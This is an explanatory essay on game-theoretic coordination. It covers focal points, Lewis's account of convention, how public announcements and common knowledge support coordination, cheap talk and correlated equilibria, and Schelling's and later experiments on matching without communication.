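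The theory also explains why players sometimes fail to coordinate. One player may notice the mark while the other misses it, or both may notice it but disagree about how likely others are to notice it. Janssen points out that a theorist who is free to guess the availabilities (the probabilities that players notice each feature) can explain almost any choice. To avoid this problem, Bacharach and Bernasconi tried to estimate the availabilities from earlier experiments with the same subjects and from the subjects' written reports.

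Janssen also thinks Bacharach's version of the principle of coordination gives players too much ability to coordinate, because it applies even when several equilibria are equally good. He prefers a stricter version that applies only when one equilibrium is best. He found that, even under this version, players who use the labels almost always do better than players who choose at random from all the options.

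### Where the predictions differ

All these theories can explain why people match more often than chance, so comparing them requires games in which they predict different choices, such as the block game. If everyone notices the ink mark but pyramids are what first come to mind, level-k players choose pyramids and match half the time. Team reasoners choose the marked cube and always match. Variable frame theory also predicts the marked cube, as long as the players who have noticed the mark think that more than half of other people have too.

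Unequal payoffs can distinguish team reasoning from level-k reasoning even when the options have no labels. In Schelling's game with three indistinguishable matches worth 10 and one match worth 9, team reasoners aim for the unique 9. Under level-k reasoning, if level-0 players choose at random among the four, a level-1 player expects 2.5 from aiming for a 10 and 2.25 from the 9, so she aims for a 10. A level-2 player expects this and also aims for a 10, as do players at every higher level.

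In the heads-or-tails game, level-k reasoning gives a more definite prediction than team reasoning or variable frame theory. If slightly more people think of heads first, every higher level chooses heads. For a team reasoner, "both choose heads" and "both choose tails" are equally good rules. Variable frame theory has the same difficulty, because each option is the only one of its kind and everyone notices both. Schelling's players could still use the custom of saying heads first, as long as each expected the other to accept it as the clue.

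Among the positive numbers, level-k players should choose whichever is most popular when people pick freely, whereas Schelling's reasoning leads to 1 even if another number is more popular.

### Lewis on precedent and convention

So far the players have faced their problem for the first time, but David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) is mainly about problems that recur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume argued in 1740 that people need to know what behaviour to expect from one another to coordinate. Lewis explained how those expectations could sustain themselves.

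Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* examines in detail David Lewis's example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company once cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. To resume the conversation, one person had to call back while the other waited. Either could have called back, but in Oberlin the original caller did.

Lewis treated precedent as a kind of salience, in which an equilibrium stands out because people reached it last time. People may tend to repeat what worked unless they have a strong reason not to. They may also expect each other to have that tendency, or expect each other to expect it. Any mixture of these would lead them back to the same equilibrium. For example, when a phone call drops, both people may remember that the original caller has always called back. Each expects the other to remember this too, so the caller calls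 and the other person waits, which gives them another instance of the precedent to remember.

No two problems are exactly alike, so following a precedent means following an analogy. Countless analogies are always available, as the puzzle of "tottom" and "bop" showed. Lewis's answer was that people happen to notice the same few and ignore the rest. He did not try to show that the shared ones were more rational.

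People can still draw more than one natural analogy from a precedent, and its usefulness depends on how they describe it. Suppose last week's set of blocks contained a single pyramid, and the two players matched on it. This week there are two pyramids and a marked cube. If both players follow the rule "choose a pyramid, as before", they have an even chance of matching. If they follow "choose the only block of its kind, as before", both will choose the marked cube, provided they have noticed the mark.

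Sugden adds practical advice about such cases. A newcomer to Oberlin has made four calls that were cut off, and each time she successfully called back. Now someone has called her and the line goes dead. "I call back" may occur to her first, but "the caller calls back" is the better guess, because everyone can easily tell who made a call and a whole town is unlikely to follow a rule that refers to her.

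Sugden also uses the example to explain how a convention might begin. If people ignore who made the original call, each person does better to wait when more than half of people call back, and to call when fewer than half do. The population therefore settles at one half, and pairs succeed half the time. Once people distinguish callers from the people they called, this balance becomes unstable. If callers happen to call back slightly more often, the people they called do better to wait, which gives callers even more reason to call back. The opposite convention would have emerged if the people they called had happened to call back slightly more often.

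An accidental pattern can start a convention only if people notice it. They would probably notice that callers tend to call back, but would be much less likely to notice an equally regular pattern in which callers call back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays and wait on other days. Janssen describes evolutionary models with a similar feedback, in which people observe part of the recent past and assume that others will go on as before. In these models, most of the population ends up following one convention for a long time, until a run of random deviations replaces it with another.

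Lewis also wanted to explain how people could have good reason to expect one another to conform. Cubitt and Sugden's *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003) reconstructs this part of his theory more formally. Schönherr's *Salience reasoning in coordination games* (2021) illustrates the argument with two friends who want to have lunch together, do not mind where, and have always gone to McDonald's rather than Wendy's. Each friend knows about the earlier lunches and knows that the other does too. These lunches give each reason to believe that the other will go to McDonald's. Each also has reason to believe that the other draws the same conclusions from the same evidence, so each can infer that the other expects her at McDonald's, that the other expects her to expect this, and so on. Each friend then has sufficient reason to go there.

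Schönherr thinks this argument undermines itself. If one friend learns that the other expects her at Wendy's, she should go to Wendy's, whatever they have done before. He concludes that once she has a belief about where the other expects her to go, it replaces the precedent as her reason, even when both point to McDonald's. But if neither friend may rely on the precedent, neither can infer that the other is relying on it. His solution is for each friend to start from the precedent while suspending judgement about what the other expects.

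He is clearly right about the Wendy's case, where the friend has separate evidence of what the other expects, but less clearly right about Lewis's case, where the precedent is the only evidence of that expectation. In Lewis's case, the expectation may add to the precedent's influence without replacing it.

Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, questions a different part of Lewis's theory, the inclusion of common knowledge in the definition of a convention. In the formal theory of knowledge that Robert Aumann and others developed, it is almost impossible for anything to become common knowledge in a large society. People may therefore keep a convention going with much less than Lewis required.

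### Gilbert's objection

Gilbert argues that salience by itself gives a rational player no reason to choose the salient option. She imagines two strangers, Sally and Joe, whom a kidnapper has locked in separate cells. Each has a board with red, blue, yellow and purple buttons. They will go free if they press the same colour and die otherwise. Both then hear a radio report that the President is celebrating his birthday with red tablecloths, clothes and food. Red now stands out to both, and each knows that it stands out to the other.

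Sally should press red if Joe will, and Joe should press red if Sally will. If she tries to reproduce his reasoning, she starts a regress, because his choice depends on what he expects her to do. Using probabilities does not help, because she still needs a reason to think he is more likely to press red than blue. The same problem arises with the marked cube, even if both players have noticed the mark and each knows that the other has.

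In another version, the radio reports that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will always avoid it. This makes red stand out more than ever, but as the color neither of them will choose.

The philosopher Jane Heal argued that choosing the salient option is the only way to coordinate, or at least the easiest and most reliable. Gilbert replies that Sally and Joe would coordinate just as well if both pressed blue. Pressing red, the salient option, is more reliable only if it is also true that people tend to choose what stands out.

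### Habit, redescription and team reasoning as replies

One reply is to add the fact that people tend to choose what stands out, which gives a rational player a reason to do so too. The tendency need not be strong. Suppose one person in ten chooses the marked cube out of habit and everyone else picks at random from all ten blocks. The marked cube then gets 19 per cent of the choices and each of the other blocks gets 9 per cent, so anyone who knows this should choose the marked cube.

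Lewis noted that nobody needs to have the habit of choosing what stands out, as long as people believe that others have it. Gilbert finds this possible but odd, since everyone would be wrong about everyone else. She thinks it more likely that people do feel a pull towards what stands out, assume that others feel it too, and see no reason to resist. Schönherr objects that a player's own impulse is irrelevant once she can predict what her partner will do. This is a fair criticism of Gilbert's version, but Lewis's version needs only a prediction about the partner's habit.

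Gilbert's main point still holds under this reply, because the reason to choose the salient option comes from experience of how people behave, not from salience and rationality alone. This is a minor problem for anyone who wants to know how people manage to coordinate, but a bigger one for a theorist who wants to show that ideally rational strangers would coordinate.

Other theorists redescribe the options to try to find a reason in the payoffs for choosing the salient one. Gauthier's attempt failed with two stations because seeking the non-salient one worked just as well. The two rules are no longer equally good when there are ten blocks, one of them marked. If everyone notices the mark, two players who both choose the marked block are certain to match, while two who both choose an unmarked block at random match one time in nine. The redescribed game has a single best rule instead of ten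 equally good matches, and under the principle of coordination the players should follow that rule.

This leaves the question of why a rational individual should accept that principle. Janssen points out that risk dominance gives the same answer in many pure coordination games, and notes that Andrew Colman has defended the principle with a different argument. But Gilbert's objection still applies, because each player has reason to follow the best rule if the other will, and neither can make the other follow it. Redescription reduces the marked cube to a hi-lo problem, but that problem also needs a solution, as player A's complaint to his coach shows.

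Gilbert agrees that people would solve more coordination problems if everyone chose the salient option, but she denies that this gives any one of them a reason to choose it. Team reasoning is the more direct reply to this objection. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", and takes the benefit to both players as her reason for doing her part. Sugden accepts that this goes beyond the usual idea of individual rationality.

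He finds that Schelling offers a practical defence of looking for a shared clue. It works for each player, given how other people actually behave, and it works better the more people do it. Everyone is also better off if all of them do it than if none do. A player who doubts that her partner thinks this way has to go back to working out what he will do, which requires evidence about his habits.

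## What a public announcement changes

A notice from the management would have solved the problem for the couple separated in the department store. Schelling imagines a conspicuous sign suggesting that people who lose each other meet at the information booth in the centre of the ground floor. The sign gives the booth a label that no other place has, and customers who read it can see that other customers are reading it too. It does not make the booth any nicer than the coffee bar or stop the couple from going elsewhere, and each still gains only by going where the other goes.

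In another of Schelling's examples, two players each write down one of the letters K, G, W, L and R. They win prizes if they write the same letter, but the letters are worth different amounts, and each player knows only her own prizes. Player 1 would get $5 for R, $4 for K, $3 for G, $2 for L and $1 for W. She proposes R, but the organiser forbids further communication before player 2 can answer. In Schelling's informal test, eight of the nine people who had received the proposal chose R, and so did most of those who had made it.

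Schelling thought the strongest argument for R was that a player who rejected it had no other obvious letter to choose. R would keep this advantage even if the organiser then made all the letters worth the same or swapped the two players' prizes. The proposal need not come from a player either, since "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal", as he wrote. A sign on the wall could tell the players to choose R when in doubt and add that everyone can see the sign.

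### How a sign answers the regress

Without a sign, the husband could never finish predicting where his wife would go. Once he has seen the sign, he expects her to go to the booth because it is the only place on it. For the same reason, he expects her to expect him there, and to expect him to expect her there. Every further level of reasoning gives the same answer, so he can stop at any level.

The rival theories of focal points all predict that the sign will help the couple meet at the booth. A level-0 player goes there because the sign has put it in her mind, and higher-level players go because they expect lower-level players to. A team reasoner sees that "go to the place on the sign" is sure to bring the couple together if both follow it, while "go to some other place" seldom will. In variable frame theory, the sign works because it is large and by the door, so both people have very likely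 noticed it.

An announcement can also replace an existing focal point. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a poor diner at the railway station. Meeting at a good restaurant is worth 3 to each of them, and meeting at the diner is worth 1. If they have made no arrangement, the station may be the natural place to meet, but they would then get only 1 each. If Susan says she is going to the second restaurant, they each get 3. Her remark is cheap talk, meaning that it binds nobody and does not change the payoffs.

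An announcement works in this way only under certain conditions:

- **Everyone concerned receives it.** A wife who came in by a side door and never passed the sign will go wherever she would have gone anyway.
- **They know that the others have received it.** If the husband read about the booth in a leaflet that he found in his shopping bag, he has to guess whether she found one in hers.
- **It picks out a single option.** A sign directing people to "the information booth" is little help in a store with three of them.
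- **It has no rival.** A second sign naming the main entrance would leave the couple guessing between two places.
- **The plan is self-enforcing.** Each person must want to follow it if the others do. Myerson advises would-be reformers to take care over this, because a game with many equilibria typically has many more combinations of strategies that are not equilibria, and people will depart from a plan if they can gain by breaking it.

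It is harder to say how much people need to know about who else has received the message, and theorists have written a good deal about this.

### How an announcement creates common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the effect of an announcement with a group of people at a barbecue, who can see the sauce on one another's faces but not on their own. Two of them, Cathy and Jennifer, are enough to show how it works. There are four possible worlds:

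| World | Cathy's face | Jennifer's face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | clean |
| 2 | messy | clean |
| 3 | clean | messy |
| 4 | messy | messy |

Suppose both Cathy and Jennifer are messy (world 4). Each sees the other's messy face, so each knows that somebody is messy. But Cathy does not know that Jennifer knows this, because Cathy cannot rule out world 3, where only Jennifer is messy. In that world, Jennifer would see a clean face and could not rule out world 1, where nobody is messy.

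The cook announces to them that at least one of them has sauce on her face, and that he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped her face. Each already knew that somebody was messy. But the announcement rules out world 1 for both of them, and each can see that the other has heard it. If they were in world 3, Jennifer would now see a clean face, conclude that she must be the messy one, and reach for a napkin at the first ring. She doesn't, so Cathy realises that they are in world 4. Jennifer reasons the same way about Cathy, and at the second ring both wipe their faces. If the cook had told each of them privately instead, neither would have learned anything, and neither would have wiped her face.

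If both spouses read a store sign in each other's sight, it becomes common knowledge that the sign names the booth. Whether either of them will go there also depends on how people treat such signs.

Some philosophers doubt that announcements ever create common knowledge in the strict sense. The encyclopedia reports an argument by Harvey Lederman in which Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 centimetres tall. They seem, obviously, to have common knowledge that the mast is over 100 centimetres. But nobody judges heights exactly, so Alice must allow that the mast looks 299 centimetres tall to Bob. She must also allow that, if it does, he has to allow that it looks 298 to her. After 200 such steps the chain reaches 100, so according to the argument they lack that common knowledge. One reply is that the chain breaks if there is a gap in the heights the two take seriously, for instance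 because they know that nobody makes masts between 100 and 300 centimetres. Lederman does not find his conclusion alarming, because he thinks people can coordinate without common knowledge.

### The electronic mail game

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that having many levels of knowledge, but not all of them, can be no better than having none. In the encyclopedia's version of his example, Lizzi and Joanna hope to eat a dinner cooked by their favourite chef, Aldo, who works at restaurant A on 51 per cent of days and at restaurant B on the rest. Meeting where Aldo is cooking is worth 2 to each of them. If only one of them goes to B, she loses 4 because she has to pay for expensive parking. Every other result is worth 0.

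Only Lizzi knows where Aldo is. Without communication, she and Joanna do best to go to A every day, which is worth 1.02 on average. So they arrange for Lizzi to e-mail Joanna whenever Aldo is at B. Their computers automatically confirm every message that arrives, including confirmations, until a message gets lost. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, the computers send about 100 messages on average on a day when Aldo is at B.

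The women nevertheless go to A every day, for the following reasons:

1. If Joanna receives nothing, Aldo is probably at A. The alternative is that he is at B and the first message went astray, which is about a hundred times less likely. She goes to A.
2. Suppose Lizzi has sent a message and received no confirmation. Either her message went astray or Joanna's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely (50.25 per cent), because Joanna could confirm only a message that had arrived. So it is more likely than not that Joanna has received nothing and is going to A. If Lizzi went to B, she would lose 4 slightly more than half the time and gain 2 at best the rest of the time, for an average of about −1. She goes to A, although she knows that Aldo is at B.
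3. Suppose Joanna has received the first message but no reply to her confirmation. Her confirmation probably went astray, in which case Lizzi is in the position just described and is going to A. So Joanna goes to A too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After fifty, each woman knows that the other knows that Aldo is at B, and so on through dozens of levels, but they still behave as if they had never communicated.

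Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, analyse the same structure with two generals who want to attack together, and they trace the failure to the confirmations. Suppose Lizzi and Joanna switch the confirmations off. When Aldo is at B, Lizzi sends one message and is 99 per cent sure it has arrived. Going to B is then worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4, or 1.94, so she goes. Joanna goes to B if she receives the message and to A if she doesn't. They now find each other and Aldo on more than 99 days in 100. With confirmations on, a sender who gets no reply knows that a message was lost, and the odds are close to even on whether it was hers or the reply. With them off, she expects no reply, so not getting one gives her no further reason to doubt that her message arrived.

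The women could also have kept the confirmations and bound themselves beforehand to act on the first message alone. The plan fails only because each is free to reconsider after counting the messages. Rubinstein found his result hard to reconcile with how people would behave, and later theorists have tried to explain the discrepancy. According to the encyclopedia, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that long chains of confirmations do not arise if sending messages or attending to them reduces a player's payoff. Lederman attributes the discrepancy to the assumption that both players are rational and that this is common knowledge. If Lizzi thinks it likely enough that Joanna will simply go to B after a few messages, she can go there too.

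### Common p-belief and the stag hunt

Counting levels of knowledge is therefore a poor way to measure how close people are to common knowledge. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better measure in 1989. For a given probability *p*, a fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. Common *p*-belief has all the levels of common knowledge, but each level requires only a probability of at least *p* instead of certainty.

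Lizzi should go to B if she thinks the probability *q* that Joanna will be there is at least 2/3, because her expected gain from going, 2*q* − 4(1 − *q*), is then not negative. Common belief at the level of 2/3 that Aldo is at B would therefore be enough for both of them to go. If a single unconfirmed message arrives, it creates common belief at the level of 0.99. With automatic confirmations, they never reach common belief even at the level of one half, however many messages arrive. Morris and Shin state the general result for games with finitely many strategies. If each player would lose by departing alone from an equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, it remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are common *p*-belief, for some *p* below 1.

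The same two-thirds threshold appears in Myerson's stag hunt. Suppose someone recommends being friendly, everyone who hears the recommendation follows it, and everyone who misses it stays aggressive. A player who hears it should then follow it only if they think the probability that the other player also heard it is at least two-thirds.

The way a message travels can therefore matter more than the number of people it reaches. If letters carry the recommendation to a random 60 per cent of the islanders, a recipient expects 30 from being friendly and 32 from being aggressive, so she ignores it, and so does everyone else. If a loudspeaker in the market square reaches the same number of people, and they meet each other there, a hearer is almost sure that the person she meets has heard it too. Being friendly is then worth nearly 50 to her, and being aggressive nearly 40.

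In the heads-or-tails game the standard is much lower, because a mismatch is no worse than an ordinary wrong guess. If people who miss the message toss a coin, someone who hears it and names the recommended side matches with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/2. This is above one half even when the other player has probably not heard the message. For example, if *r* is 10 per cent, the probability of matching is 55 per cent.

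Morris and Shin describe another result that helps when the safer plan is also the recommended one. If all the players start from the same probabilities and need less than 50 per cent confidence in one another to follow a plan, a fact that was very likely from the start will usually be common belief at the level they need, even if they communicate poorly. For example, if the fact had a 99 per cent chance of being true and the players need 40 per cent confidence, it is common belief at that level at least 97 per cent of the time.

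But common *p*-belief may not be enough when people choose from a continuous range. In Morris and Shin's example, two friends choose where to stand on a street with an open-air bar at 0 and a restaurant at 1. They want to be as close together as possible, but they also prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One friend can see the weather, while the other has a forecast that is right, say, 95 per cent of the time. On a dry day, the first friend sees a 5 per cent chance that the other is at the restaurant, so she stands at 0.05. The other allows for this and for his own doubts, and moves to 0.095. The adjustments continue until both choose the same spot whatever the weather. An announcement would therefore help them more if it named one place than if it said "the bar if it is dry, the restaurant if it is wet".

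### Recommendations as correlated equilibria

A recommendation can do more than choose between two equally good plans. In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, which covers recommendations in general. In his model, a device picks a combination of strategies at random, with probabilities the players know, and recommends to each player her part of it. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring her recommendation when the others follow theirs.

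In the version of heads or tails where matching on heads pays $3 to player 1 and $2 to player 2, and matching on tails pays the reverse, the mixed equilibrium gave them $1.20 each. Now an outsider tosses a coin in front of both players and recommends that they both name the side that comes up. If it is heads, player 2 would prefer to match on tails, but he expects player 1 to name heads, so he names heads too and gets $2 rather than nothing. They match every time, and each averages $2.50. A traffic light works in much the same way, giving one driver priority now and the other a minute later.

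Everyone hears a public recommendation in full, so the combination it names has to be an equilibrium. Private recommendations can include combinations that are not equilibria. In a standard example, each of two drivers either yields or goes first. They get 6 each if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A public coin toss between the two equilibria, in which only one driver yields, gives them 4.5 each on average. A device can instead choose with equal probability among these two combinations and "both yield", and tell each driver only her own instruction. A driver told to yield expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. A driver told to go first expects 7 from obeying and 6 from disobeying. Both therefore obey, and they average 5 each. The instructions must stay private because a driver who knew that the other had also been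 told to yield would go first.

In a correlated equilibrium, following a recommendation can be rational if the others follow it, but that doesn't mean people will agree to use one. Farrell and Rabin note that partners who prefer different equilibria could share the gains fairly this way, but they think each would more likely argue for his or her favourite.

### When the announcer is also a player

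In many games the message comes from a player, who has her own reasons for sending it. Suppose player 1 in the stag hunt promises to be friendly. Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise is worthless, because she would make it whatever she intended to do. If she intends to be friendly, she wants player 2 to be friendly too, because she will then get 50 instead of 0. If she intends to be aggressive, she still wants him to be friendly, because she will get 40 instead of 20. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do". He also quotes Harsanyi, who wrote that Aumann's argument had convinced him to rely on risk dominance alone.

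Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) point out in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* that this argument does not apply if a player who chooses the safe strategy earns the same whatever the other player does. If aggression, the safe strategy here, always earned 20, an aggressive player would gain nothing from a false promise.

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that can make a message believable. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will name heads" is both in the matching game, and a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is neither. A promise to hunt stag in the stag hunt is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that Aumann's argument had force but still suspected that talking would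 help.

Joseph Farrell had already replied to Aumann in 1988, in a passage that Charness quotes. He distinguished between a player who chooses her move before she speaks and one who chooses afterwards. If player 1 has already chosen to be aggressive, she can only gain by misleading player 2, and Farrell accepted that Aumann's criticism is then "compelling". If she speaks before choosing, her promise may change what she wants to do, because once she thinks player 2 has believed her, she expects him to be friendly, and her best choice is to be friendly too.

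Schlag and Vida (2013) turn this reply into a formal model in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*. They assume that the listener believes a set of possible messages whenever the speaker would then want to tell the truth. This condition holds when player 1 speaks before choosing, because she wants to hunt whichever animal player 2 believes she will hunt. She can therefore announce stag, and both players hunt it. The condition fails when she speaks after choosing, because a player who has already chosen rabbits would still prefer the other to hunt stag and so would have reason to lie. Player 2 therefore ignores what she says.

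Their model assumes a listener who is ready to believe, which is much of what Aumann disputed. A speaker who expected player 2 to dismiss her promise would be right to be aggressive, and player 2 would then be right to dismiss it. To keep her promise, she needs two-thirds confidence that he believes her. The promise can therefore be believed and kept, or dismissed and broken, and both outcomes are consistent. In experiments, Charness found that promises worked very well when players made them before choosing, while Clark and colleagues found a much weaker effect.

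### An announcer with no stake in the game

Aumann's objection applies to a speaker who profits from being believed. An outsider with no stake in the result has no motive to mislead the players, and because she is not playing, she makes no promise she could break. The manager of a store, for example, gains nothing by sending a husband and wife to different floors.

The outsider does not know what the players intend, so player 2 learns from her only that player 1 has heard the same recommendation, not that player 1 is trustworthy. He still has to judge whether player 1 will follow it. If he is less than two-thirds sure, he should be aggressive, however honest the outsider is. In a pure coordination game he needs much less assurance, because he would lose nothing by following the recommendation.

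Schelling tested an impartial recommendation in a game with conflicting interests. One player has lost $16 and the other has found it, and each must write down a claim. If the claims total more than $16, neither player gets anything. The loser has offered a $2 reward and the finder has demanded half. A respected mediator then suggests $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder, tells each that he is making the same suggestion to the other, and leaves without waiting for an answer. All fifteen people in Schelling's sample, eight losers and seven finders, claimed exactly what the mediator suggested. The sample was tiny and the money was imaginary, but the case meets every condition for an effective announcement, including that each player knows the other has received it.

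An announcement can still be worth following when the announcer has a stake in the outcome. If a café owner put up the only sign in the store, directing couples who had lost each other to his café, they would do well to meet there. They would have reason to hesitate only if his motive made each of them doubt that the other would follow the sign.

### Why following an announcement is itself a convention

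Farrell and Rabin point out that cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which listeners ignore every message. A speaker who will be ignored may as well send random messages, which listeners are then right to ignore. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists no matter how useful the messages could have been.

People could also coordinate by responding to messages in an unusual way. If everyone did the opposite of what a sign recommended, a sign with the word "heads" would lead both players to name tails, and they would win just as often. Gilbert raised this difficulty about the two railway stations. It is less serious with five letters, because two players who avoid R and choose among the other letters at random match only one time in four.

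Farrell and Rabin regard the babbling equilibrium as absurd for people who share a language. They think listeners start with the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. That is surely how most people treat a sign in a store. But nobody could deduce this habit from the payoffs, so an announcement works because of an existing convention. Likewise, if a voice on the radio told Gilbert's kidnapped strangers to press red, Sally would have a reason to do so only if she expected Joe to.

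Relying on a convention in this way is still a great improvement. The precedent in Oberlin helped only people whose telephone calls had been cut off, while the habit of following clear public notices helps with problems that nobody has met before, including choosing among five letters. Strangers with no shared history can use it as long as each has seen other people follow notices.

Jamison (2012), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, has a different objection to babbling equilibria. They presuppose that players already know how the others will treat messages, even though the conversation is their first interaction. In his model, the players begin with a shared forecast of what each will do and can talk for as long as they like. An announcement is credible if it is close to a best reply, either to the current forecast or to what the others have been announcing, and each credible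 announcement shifts the forecast a little. If the conversation settles, it does so on a Nash equilibrium. If the players also avoid ways of talking that could never benefit them, that equilibrium is efficient. Jamison gets this result by requiring listeners to take credible announcements into account, so his model does not explain why they listen.

### Rival announcements and lone speakers

When several people make announcements at once, the messages may cancel out. Farrell and Rabin compare the result to two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. If the players don't mind which option they choose, they can solve this by talking longer. Suppose two players in the heads-or-tails game each call out a side at random, go with it if they agree, and otherwise try again. If they still haven't agreed when the talking ends, they guess. One round raises their chance of a match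 from 50 to 75 per cent, and three rounds raise it to about 94 per cent.

More talk is less helpful when the players want different things. If player 1 gets $3 from heads and player 2 gets $3 from tails, each may keep calling for their own side, hoping the other will give way. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one of them. He found that talking helped them coordinate some of the time, but could not make them coordinate every time if their interests conflicted even slightly. Farrell and Rabin add that a rigid social convention may serve such players better than conversation. But they also cite a result by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least as much as he would get from the other's favorite equilibrium, since he can always let the other choose.

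When only one person can communicate, that person can announce a plan without having to argue for it. Schelling imagined two parachutists who land in different places and need to find each other, though both dislike walking. If one announces that his transmitter works but his receiver doesn't, and that he will wait where he is, the other has to do all the walking, because he would not hear a counter-offer. In a related test, one player knew where both players were and the other knew only his own position. Most of the uninformed players stayed put, and nearly all the informed ones walked the whole way.

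A publicly announced plan can be self-enforcing and still mainly benefit the person who announced it. In Myerson's game of the valuable object, a player who is the only one able to say "I claim it" can expect to get 99. The listener gets nothing, but she would lose 1 by fighting for it. Jamison observes that a player who stays silent leaves the others free to steer expectations towards the equilibrium they prefer, so it cannot hurt her to make an announcement too.

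### Overreaction to a mistaken announcement

A sign that recommends R does no harm if G would have worked equally well. Mistakes matter more when people want to be right as well as to match each other. For example, firms may want to suit their output to a market of unknown size while staying in line with other firms. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modeled this situation in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In the model, each person has a private estimate of the true figure, and everyone sees the same public signal, such as an official forecast. Each person then chooses a number between her best guess at the truth and the average she expects the others to choose.

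Call the importance of matching *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *a* be the precision of the public signal and *b* that of each private estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). In equilibrium, people give it a weight of

*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))

which is larger whenever matching has any importance.

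Suppose the public and private estimates are equally precise and *r* is 0.75. A person who cared only about the truth would give them equal weight. But if everyone else gives half the weight to the public estimate, it also helps her predict what they will choose, so her best weight on it is about 69 per cent. If the others do the same, her best weight rises to 76 per cent, and with further adjustments it approaches 80. Now let the true figure be 100 and the public estimate 110, while the private estimates are right on average. People who also want to match each other would then choose 108 on average, compared with 105 if they cared only about the truth.

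An imprecise public forecast can make people less accurate than they would be without it. With *r* still at 0.75, a forecast one-eighth as precise as a private estimate should get a weight of one-ninth, but people give it one-third. Their average squared error is then a third larger than if nobody had published the forecast. A forecast more than half as precise as a private estimate makes them more accurate, because the information in it outweighs the overreaction.

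The mistake still affects people who know about it. Someone who has learned that the true figure is 100 but expects the others to choose 108 on average does best to choose 106.

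## Experiments in which people coordinate without communicating

The benefit of an announcement depends on how well people would coordinate without one. Schelling gathered early evidence by giving his puzzles to a few dozen people, whom he called an unscientific sample. When he asked them to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, 36 named heads and 6 named tails.

The coordination index turns counts like these into a chance of matching. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is the sum, over all the options, of

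*m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Schelling's 42 respondents form 861 possible pairs. In 630 of these both people named heads, and in 15 both named tails, so the index is 645/861, or about 0.75. People who chose by tossing a coin would match about half the time. The index is slightly lower than the sum of the squared shares because it leaves out pairings of a person with herself. Because it counts every possible pair, it also doesn't depend on who was paired with whom in the experiment.

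Some of his other puzzles had many more possible answers:

| Puzzle | Most common answer | People who gave it | Chance that two people both gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 | 73% |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 | 34% |
| Split $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 | 77% |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 | 8% |
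| Vote for the winner of a second ballot | Robinson, the leader on the first | 20 of 22 | 82% |
| Choose a meeting place on a map | The bridge | 7 of 8 | 75% |

The last column falls much faster than the one before it. More than a quarter of the respondents chose a million dollars, but two respondents picked at random would both have chosen it only one time in twelve. Of the 41 respondents, 38 named a power of ten, but there are many powers of ten to choose from. Two of the three exceptions were $64 and $64,000, the top prizes on two American quiz shows. Answers were also split when Schelling asked people to circle one of the numbers 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555. Of the 41 people, 37 chose one of the first three, but only slightly more chose 7 than 100.

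On the map with a single house, which eleven of the fifteen people chose, 55 of the 105 possible pairs would have met.

Schelling did not always know which feature his respondents would use to coordinate. In the voting puzzle, Robinson led Jones by 29 votes to 28 on the first ballot. Schelling wrote another version in which the two tied, to show how hard it is to coordinate when nobody is ahead. But 16 of 18 people voted for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier in the list.

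Schelling also asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York City if they had made no arrangement. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. He suspected that the station was popular partly because he had found his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut, and people from there usually arrive in New York by train at Grand Central. Visitors from abroad might have agreed equally well on some other place, or not at all.

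### Picking freely and trying to match

Schelling had no comparison group, so the 36 people who chose heads may have done so to match their partners, or they may have said the first thing that came to mind, as they would have without a partner.

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) gave the same questions to two groups. One group could answer however they liked, while people in the other tried to match the answer of a partner they could not identify or talk to.

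People were much more likely to give the same answer when they were trying to match a partner. When 88 people who weren't trying to match were asked to write down any day of the year, they gave 75 different dates, and a random pair had about a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. Among those trying to match, 44 per cent wrote Christmas Day, and the chance was about 24 per cent. When the question was to name any year, no more than 8 per cent of the people choosing freely gave the same one. Among those trying to match, 61 per cent wrote 1990, then the current year, which raised the chance of a match from about 3 per cent to 38 per cent.

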